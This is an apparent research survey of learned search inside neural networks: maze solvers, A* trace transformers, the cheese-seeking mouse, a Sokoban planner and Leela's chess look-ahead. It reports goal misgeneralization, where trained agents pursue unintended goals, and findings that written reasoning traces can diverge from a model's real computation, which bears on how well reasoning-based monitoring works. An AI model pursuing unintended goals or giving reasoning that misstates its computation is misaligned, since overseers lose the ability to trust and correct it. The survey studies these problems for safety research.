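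Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem overthinking and largely prevent it with two changes. The network receives the picture of the maze again at every repetition, so the original maze is always available to it. During training, the network also runs for a random number of repetitions, then starts again from the result and has to produce the solution after a further random number. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular repetition, such as the fifth.

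The new network trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions, yet it solved about 97% of 59 × 59 mazes when it ran longer. Without the new training procedure it solved 83%, and without the repeated picture no network could handle mazes of that size. On 100 mazes of 201 × 201, the new network got 74 completely right after about 2,000 repetitions. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464.

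Bansal and colleagues also interfered with the network while it ran. They let it solve a 13 × 13 maze, then set all its activations to zero, and it solved the maze again. When they replaced the activations with those from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input image. When they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, it corrected its answer within a few repetitions. The network therefore seems to keep adjusting its answer to fit the maze, but these experiments don't show which algorithm it uses.

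### Filling in dead ends

The training mazes never had loops, so only one route joined any two cells, and the start was always at a dead end. The experiments so far kept both features. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) varied them in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested the network from Bansal and colleagues and one from Anil and colleagues that is designed to repeat its calculation until the result stops changing.

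| Change to the test mazes | Network from Bansal and colleagues | Network from Anil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99 × 99 | Solved every maze | Nearly perfect up to 59 × 59, then worse |
| Start not restricted to dead ends (9 × 9) | Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% |
| Loops added | Accuracy fell steeply | Accuracy fell steeply |

Extra repetitions were enough to solve the larger mazes but did not help with the other two changes. A test that varied only size would have suggested that the first network had learned to solve mazes in general.

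Its mistakes on mazes with loops point to a simpler method called dead-end filling. The algorithm finds an open cell, other than the start or goal, that has only one open neighbour, turns it into a wall, and repeats. Suppose a corridor A–B–C–D–G leads from the start A to the goal G, with a side branch C–E–F. F has one open neighbour, so the algorithm fills it in. E then has only one open neighbour, so the algorithm fills it in too, leaving only the corridor. If another passage joined F to D, the cells C, E, F and D would form a loop in which each cell has at least two open neighbours. The algorithm would fill in none of them and leave the whole loop in its answer.

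Like dead-end filling, the network leaves loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues compared the two on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and their outputs matched 98.8% of the time. The shared mistakes matter most here, because every correct method gives the same answer on a maze with only one route. But the network often fails if the start has several open neighbours, while dead-end filling works wherever the start is.

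A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, had arrived at the same algorithm by examining the network's intermediate outputs. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the researcher retrained the network on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output after each repetition. Dead ends darkened first, and the dark areas spread along the corridors, stopping at each junction until all but one of the branches had filled. This evidence comes from a single maze, but it covers the network's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

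The same post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says it is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Even that label is generous by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because dead-end filling applies a local rule to every cell and never compares one route with another. The work led to a study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Extra thinking steps also help that network, and the case that it plans is stronger.

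It is also unclear what the repetitions converge to. If d is the maze and uⱼ stands for the network's activations after j repetitions, then each repetition computes

uⱼ = T(uⱼ₋₁, d)

where T is the repeated block. Bansal and colleagues found that the activations changed less and less, and suggested that they settle at a fixed point, where another repetition changes nothing. Knutson and colleagues followed the network for 3,400 repetitions. On most mazes it ended up alternating between two sets of activations, and on a few it alternated between two loops of them. At 9 × 9, only 15 of 100 mazes led to a fixed point, and at larger sizes none did. The answers were right all the same, because the output layers turned both sets of activations into the same picture. The network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point but still got some 69 × 69 mazes wrong. Whether a network settles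 is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the solution, and a program that waited for the activations to stop changing might wait forever.

When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the training mazes, even a small number greatly improved overall accuracy. But the retrained networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. Ye and colleagues likewise got the cleanest algorithm for graph connectivity from restricted training data. More varied data removes some shortcuts, but it can also remove the regularity that made a simple algorithm sufficient.

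### Transformers that write out a search

A transformer can spend more computation on a large maze by writing out intermediate steps. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, trained transformers to write out a run of A∗ (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm, before giving a route. A∗ keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet examined, and always examines the cell n with the lowest value of

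f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps left. In a maze, the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.

In a 3 × 3 example from the paper, the start is at (0, 2) and the goal is at (1, 0). The start has g = 0 and h = 3. The algorithm examines the start and adds the cell (0, 1), with g = 1 and h = 2. It then examines that cell and adds (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with g = 2 and h = 1. It happens to examine (0, 0) next, and adds the goal. The written record, called a trace, lists each cell with its g and h whenever the algorithm adds or examines it, so it includes (1, 1) even though the final route doesn't use that cell.

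Transformers trained on traces did much better than those trained only on routes, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer. The smallest model trained on traces outperformed much larger models trained without them. The models trained on traces reproduced A∗'s output exactly on more than 90% of test mazes, even though the traces were thousands of symbols long.

Lehnert and colleagues then used a model's own traces to shorten its search. For each Sokoban puzzle in the training set, they had the model write 32 traces, kept the shortest one that led to an optimal solution, and trained the model further on the traces they kept. After three rounds, the model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A∗, and it solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally. They conclude that the model had found a more efficient way to search, which assumes that it gets its answer by carrying out the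 search it writes.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and wrote a program to check every step of a trace against the rules of A∗. They counted a route as correct if it reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

A model trained on loop-free mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of its correct routes came after a valid trace. For a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, that share was only 81.1%. In a separate experiment, it fell from 87.9% on problems of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct routes after invalid traces in the original models from Lehnert and colleagues.

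This alone is fairly weak evidence against the assumption, because one wrong symbol among thousands makes a trace invalid, and a trace with a small error could still lead the model to the right route. Valmeekam and colleagues then tested the assumption more directly by shuffling the traces among the training problems, so that each maze kept its correct route but had a trace from an unrelated maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. The cave-like mazes, which have open chambers and loops, were new to all the models.

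| Training mazes | Trace in training | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote what looked like a search of some other maze, often starting in the wrong place or passing through walls. They then gave a correct route through the real maze, so the route can't have come from the written search.

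Irrelevant text may help because each symbol still brings another forward pass, and the maze models may use the extra positions for storage, as the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues used commas. Valmeekam and colleagues did not look inside the models to check. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes more generally that the words in written reasoning carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that their meaning as English may not matter.

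The shuffled traces show that a model can write one search and get its answer some other way. This result may not extend to models trained on correct traces, since training on useful text may teach a network to use it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) finds that models solving multiplication and dynamic programming problems do about as well when their written steps contain only the numbers and symbols, which suggests that these steps store intermediate results.

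Valmeekam and colleagues also got a less clear result when they further trained a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 loop-free mazes and tested it on mazes from a different loop-free generator. It solved 78.2% of the test mazes after training on routes alone, 76.6% with shuffled traces and 99.3% with correct ones. They treat these results as largely consistent with their others, but the content of the traces appears to have made a large difference. The benefit didn't extend to cave-like mazes, where the model trained on routes alone did best.

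The evidence that the smaller models had not learned A∗ is stronger. A companion experiment gave the model trained on correct loop-free traces 100 very easy problems, with only open space between the start and the goal. A∗ solves these almost immediately. The model solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 symbols.

Further training can also weaken the link between the trace and the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which has a model try out answers and reinforces the successful ones. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. They argue against relying on written reasoning for safety monitoring without evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation. Researchers could look for that evidence in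 a maze model by altering a step in its trace and checking whether the route changes as A∗ would require.

### Maze transformers as toy mesa-optimizers

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) proposed looking for search inside small transformers that write only the route through a maze. The researchers planned to train the models on a list of a maze's passages, a start and a goal, then examine how the models choose at each fork. They would look for mechanisms including attention between neighbouring cells, removal of dead ends, and exploration of several paths at once. They also planned to train probes for cells further along the route, and to try redirecting the network by changing its representation of the goal. They thought it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search at all.

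The proposal reported no results. The group's later paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), reported that the transformers had learned an internal map of the maze that simple probes could read. Both a network that searches for a route and one that fills in dead ends would need such a map, so the finding doesn't settle whether these transformers are mesa-optimizers. The training mazes make the question harder to answer, because most had only one route and so didn't require the network to compare route lengths.

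### The mouse and the cheese

The maze experiments most often cited in discussions of mesa-optimization are about which goal an agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ran past it to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea for this kind of experiment to Hubinger in 2019.

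Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed policies d

The weights η express how plausible each reward or policy is before anyone sees the agent act. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward but P_agent is higher than P_device on average, which means that having some other goal explains its behaviour better than having no goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated these values only for a small grid world. In their larger experiments, they inferred a plausible alternative goal from the agent's behaviour.

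One of those experiments closely resembles the red door imagined by Hubinger and colleagues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, continued to favour the corner until the training region for the cheese was quite large.

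In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance still helped predict the choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A planner that compared route lengths would ignore straight-line distance, so the network's choice of goal probably depends at least partly on a heuristic about how close the cheese looks.

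About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with those from other mazes, a form of activation patching. The preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the location of the cheese.

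The researchers could then steer the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also contain information about its location.

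This is good causal evidence that the network represents a target and that the target affects where the mouse goes. It isn't evidence of search, because many simpler mechanisms also take a target as input. A rule such as "take the open passage that leads most directly towards the marked cell" would follow the mark wherever an experimenter put it, without considering any complete route. Dead-end filling can be redirected too. When Bansal and colleagues moved the end of the maze, their network drew a new path. Mini and colleagues did not identify any alternative routes inside the mouse's network, or any scores for choosing between them.

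The same distinction applies to goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone, whereas a mesa-objective has to guide a search inside the network. A mouse with no internal search can still run skilfully to the wrong corner. The cheese experiments support the concern that training can produce competent agents with unintended goals, and suggest this can happen without a mesa-optimizer. A general test for goals has to work whether or not the network searches internally.

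## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if that box then blocks the way for another. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will often get stuck, so good play seems to require planning.

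Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes in a 10 × 10 grid. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, meaning that the network learned only from these rewards, without a copy of the rules or a simulator in which to try out moves.

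The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers stored there with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights across the grid. The three layers run three times before each move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence, and the stored numbers carry over to the next move.

The trained network solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. Three networks with planning procedures built into their design solved between 56% and 84%. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, performance fell by only 3.5%. But high scores alone are not strong evidence of planning, because a large network with no memory between moves solved 96% of the ordinary levels.

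Giving the network more time provided a better clue. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The extra steps raised the success rate by about 5% on a set of harder levels, each of which a smaller network had failed ten times. A recurrent network that did not preserve the layout of the grid did not improve. As with the maze networks, the result did not show which iterative process the network was using.

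### Pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of this network at FAR AI and released it for others to study. With 1.29 million parameters, it is small enough to examine in detail. Giving the network six extra steps at the start raised its success rate on the medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early push onto a target makes the level unsolvable. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

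The player sometimes walks in a full circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score by 0.1 points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a shorter account by the same team, calls this pacing and interprets it as a way for the network to get enough computation for harder levels.

Several findings support that interpretation. Most of the circles begin in the first few moves, when a mistake can do the most damage, and forcing the player to stand still for six steps removes about 75% of the circles that begin in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced 13,702 circles that occurred during play with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of cases, the player then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps, so the network usually needed only the extra time that circling gave it.

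Pacing may not be a deliberate strategy. A probe trained to detect whether the player was walking in a circle had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 31.0 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering "yes". The network seems to have no clear representation that it is pacing. Perhaps the player wanders when the plan is incomplete, and training never removed the habit because the benefit of the added computation outweighed the penalty.

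In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought the evidence strongly suggested search but said they could not rule out "multi-step heuristics". They had looked for several plans represented at once, and for values the network might use to choose between them, and had found neither.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a similar network that they had trained. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

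Bush and colleagues trained two probes and applied each to every square separately. One predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe has only 160 parameters and takes as input the activations for a single square, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the raw picture of the board did much worse. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more and more accurately.

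They then changed the network's plan by editing its activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and made the edits so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route pointed along that route. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the network solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random vectors of about the same size.

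| Layer edited | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker because it consists of examples. In some, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. The routes also appeared to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compared to parallel bidirectional search.

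Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of probe on their own network. Editing the box directions often changed what the player did, but editing the player's directions succeeded only 20.7% of the time, even counting the best of several attempts. The choice of levels probably explains much of the difference from Bush and colleagues' results. In levels with two routes for the player, the player first has to walk to the boxes, so its own route matters. In ordinary play, the plan for the boxes usually determines where the player must go.

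Being able to read a plan from a network also doesn't show that the network plans well. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box movements almost as accurately from a network with no memory between moves, which solved only 59.4% of the medium levels. Researchers had to examine the weights to find out how a network forms its plan.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of the mechanism in FAR AI's network. They presented a later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), at the machine learning conference ICLR. The three layers have 96 channels between them, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square, viewed across the whole grid. The researchers inspected every channel and sorted them as follows:

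| Type of channel | Number | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Combined | 29 | Movements in several directions |
| Next move | 8 | The move that the player is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player |
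| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels, which contain the plan. A small board shows how they work. A box stands in row 2, column 2 of an open area, and its target is in row 4, column 4, counting rows from the top and columns from the left. The box can reach the target with a single turn, either by moving down and then right or by moving right and then down.

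The network's first filters detect boxes and targets and start short route segments near them. On the box's square, both "down" and "right" become active. The square above the target gets "down" and the square to its left gets "right", because a box pushed in that direction from either square lands on the target.

Another set of weights extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Extension in a straight line is stronger than extension round a corner, so a piece of route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Negative contributions at walls and targets stop it from going too far. Leaving out pieces that lead nowhere, the board then looks like this:

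| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | Box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| Row 3 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| Row 4 | → | → | Target |

Both routes are now complete, and the network has to choose between them on the box's square. There, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other, an arrangement called winner-takes-all. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that at each update a direction gains half its own value and loses half of the other's:

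down′ = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

right′ = 1.5 × right − 0.5 × down

If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, the values are 0.65 and 0.45 after one update, 0.75 and 0.35 after two, and 0.95 and 0.15 after three. The gap doubles each time, so a slight advantage soon becomes a clear decision.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible in the activations before the player's first move, but by the second move only the "down" route was still active, because the down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the right channels do. When the researchers set the weights between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

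The network also needs a way to store moves for later. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, winner-takes-all would erase the second move. The network therefore has separate long-term channels, which represent moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead and are not subject to winner-takes-all. Once the first box has crossed, the second move passes into a short-term channel.

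To turn the plan into a move, the player channels copy the box's route, shifted to the squares from which the player has to push. They also extend a route from the player to the box. The next-move channels then pick out the direction on the player's current square.

### Backing out of a dead end

Sometimes the piece of route that grows most strongly leads to a dead end. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction where it could have turned, then turned later and hit a wall. The activation at the wall became strongly negative, and the weights that extend routes carried this negative value back towards the junction. The activation for going straight on weakened there until the activation for turning was stronger, and the new branch connected with the route from the box.

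Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by forcing the activation at the wall to be positive, after which the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit across 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values there also come from the competition between directions.

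### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels contain the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had stored over time. They replaced the activations with ones that the network computes from the previous board position alone, starting with an empty memory. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels, initially 76.6%, by 57.6% in relative terms (about 44 percentage points). Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5% (about 8 percentage points). Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

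They also edited channels to try to make the player take a different move, in a sample of 10,000 moves. Edits to the two kinds of next-move channel succeeded 99.7% and 98.9% of the time, which is unsurprising because these channels lead almost directly to the output. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, which is more informative and slightly better than the 82.5% they got with the earlier probe. Edits to the player channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, but the sample included many moves in which the player was already pushing a box, when these channels have little influence.

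The account also explains a failure on larger levels. The final part of the network accepts only 10 × 10 grids, but the researchers ran the rest on bigger grids and used a probe to read the next move. In one set of levels, where boxes must travel through zigzag corridors, the network solved every size up to 15 × 15 and none larger. In the activations, a route fades as it gets longer and disappears after about 10 to 15 squares. Training never required longer routes in a single stretch, since its levels had only 8 × 8 squares inside the walls.

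If the stored activations are fading, strengthening the weights that maintain them should help. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the junction. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic. The network therefore failed on long corridors because the signal was too weak, and its procedure still worked when the researchers strengthened that signal.

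Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same structure. All had short-term and long-term path channels and weights that extend routes in both directions, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The original network had that pattern after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps, and most of the benefit from extra time on medium levels appeared within the first 70 million.

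Much remains unexplained. Individual weights often don't follow the neat patterns seen in the averages. The researchers don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, and moving an obstacle or the player by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, so the explanation may not cover some of what the network does to avoid getting stuck.

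### Search, or something like it

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but more cautiously describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

A mesa-optimizer has to search, and the evidence for search is stronger here than for any network in the earlier sections. On the board with two routes, the network represents both candidates at once and selects one by comparing their strengths. The researchers had looked for this in 2024 without success. The dead-end-filling maze network never compares routes. In the Bellman-Ford circuit, the designers built in the choice of the smallest message, whereas training on reward alone produced the candidates, pruning and competition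 in the Sokoban network. The network's design still helped, because storing numbers for each square and updating them repeatedly is well suited to growing routes across a grid.

A standard Sokoban program considers positions of the whole board, so it can predict where every box will be after a series of pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network instead treats each box separately. It also has no single score for a complete plan, since the competition takes place square by square. This may be why it can fail on levels that look easy. In one level from the 2024 paper, the player tries forever to put two boxes on the same target. A program that scored complete plans would reject this plan because it leaves another target empty.

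The training reward favours short solutions by subtracting 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter route, but only because that route connects with the target first and then suppresses the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They set the stored activations so that each route had two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, because straight-line extension made that route's activation stronger when it reached the target. When they left three squares on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore prefers short routes because of how quickly activations spread, and it doesn't compute route lengths to compare them.

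The network has an output that estimates future reward, which should reflect the penalty for each step. This output guides training, but the network doesn't use it to choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably just counts the active squares in the path channels, in which case it depends on a plan the network has already made.

The claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer is harder to accept because Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicit objective. The nearest thing in the network is the set of filters that detect targets and start routes from them, together with the activations that indicate how well a route is doing. These make the network connect boxes to targets, but no separate part represents that goal or measures how far a whole plan achieves it. If an objective can be spread across filters and activations, the network is a small mesa-optimizer. Under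 a stricter reading, it searches for routes but has no explicit mesa-objective. The stricter reading fits the 2019 definition better, though a definition that excludes a network that prunes candidate routes and chooses between them may be too narrow to be useful for safety.

The network's goal is also closely tied to this one game. Targets appear as red squares in its input, and its filters respond to that colour. In training, putting a box on a red square always earned the reward, so the network never had to distinguish red squares from rewarded ones. If an experimenter moved the reward to squares of another colour, the network would presumably keep planning routes to the red ones, much as the mouse ran to the corner when the cheese was not there. Unlike in the mouse's case, researchers can identify the filters that would cause the mistake and the process that would turn it into a plan.

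## Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network can run for extra steps before choosing a move, and it stores its plan from one move to the next. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has only one forward pass per position, but it can still find combinations that people solve by working out several moves ahead.

In a normal game, Leela runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of relying on that one pass. The search tries out possible continuations, guided by the network's policy output, which gives every legal move a probability, and its value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Moves with a high probability or a good estimated outcome get more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Programmers wrote this search, so it is not evidence of mesa-optimization. Researchers who study learned search switch the tree search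 off and let the network play the move that its policy output rates highest.

There is some reason to expect the network itself to search, because its policy output learned to match the results of tree searches. For each training position, the target was the share of visits that a search gave to each move. A network could approach this target by searching internally or by amortized optimization, which means producing good answers directly from learned patterns, without running a new search for each problem.

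Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without explicit search. It learned from positions in 10 million games, using win probabilities from Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search. The transformer estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master", because online ratings run well above those from games played in person. The same transformer scored only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. Explicit search still made a large difference in that tournament, where Leela's network scored 2292 by itself and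 2858 with a tree search of 400 simulations.

Most studies of look-ahead use an older version of Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela has since moved to the design that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues describe in *Chessformer* (2026). The new design added more than 100 rating points and helped the engine beat Stockfish in computer tournaments. Both versions keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention carries information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. If the network represents future moves, the squares involved in those moves are a natural place to look for the representations.

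### Choosing the puzzles

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses chess puzzles to test whether a network looks ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, which opens a line to the black king, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook reaching h4 should help it choose the knight's move.

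Many puzzles don't need look-ahead, because the right move fits a familiar pattern. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them with the help of a much weaker network, which had only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met these conditions:

- The weaker network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, so the moves were hard to find.
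- Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%, so the researchers knew which continuation to look for inside it.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one obvious reply and therefore one third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) were left. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original puzzles was 47%. The results below are weaker on puzzles without this feature, so they describe a narrow class of sharp positions and may be weak evidence about ordinary play.

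### Evidence that future moves matter

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each position with a different best move. They added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece. They selected changes that brought the probability Leela's network assigned to the original solution below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. Patching with such a change should reveal what lets Leela's network solve puzzles that the weaker one can't.

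They ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In early layers, the altered square had the largest effect because the inputs differ only there. In late layers, the largest effect came from the square where the first move lands, which the output uses to score that move. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%.

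One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow how pieces move, for example by linking a square to those a rook could reach from it. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

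Finally, a probe given the square where the first move lands could predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so the probe doesn't solve the puzzles by itself. But in Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that it would have been very unclear how to interpret the probe's results without other evidence.

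Jenner also described limits of the other experiments. Some puzzles showed no effect, even after filtering. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but so did unrelated changes. The group had no edit that made the network switch to a different line of play, whereas Bush and colleagues had edits that changed the plans in their Sokoban network.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

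*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still predict where those moves would land, but less accurately the further ahead the move was. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though better than on an untrained network.

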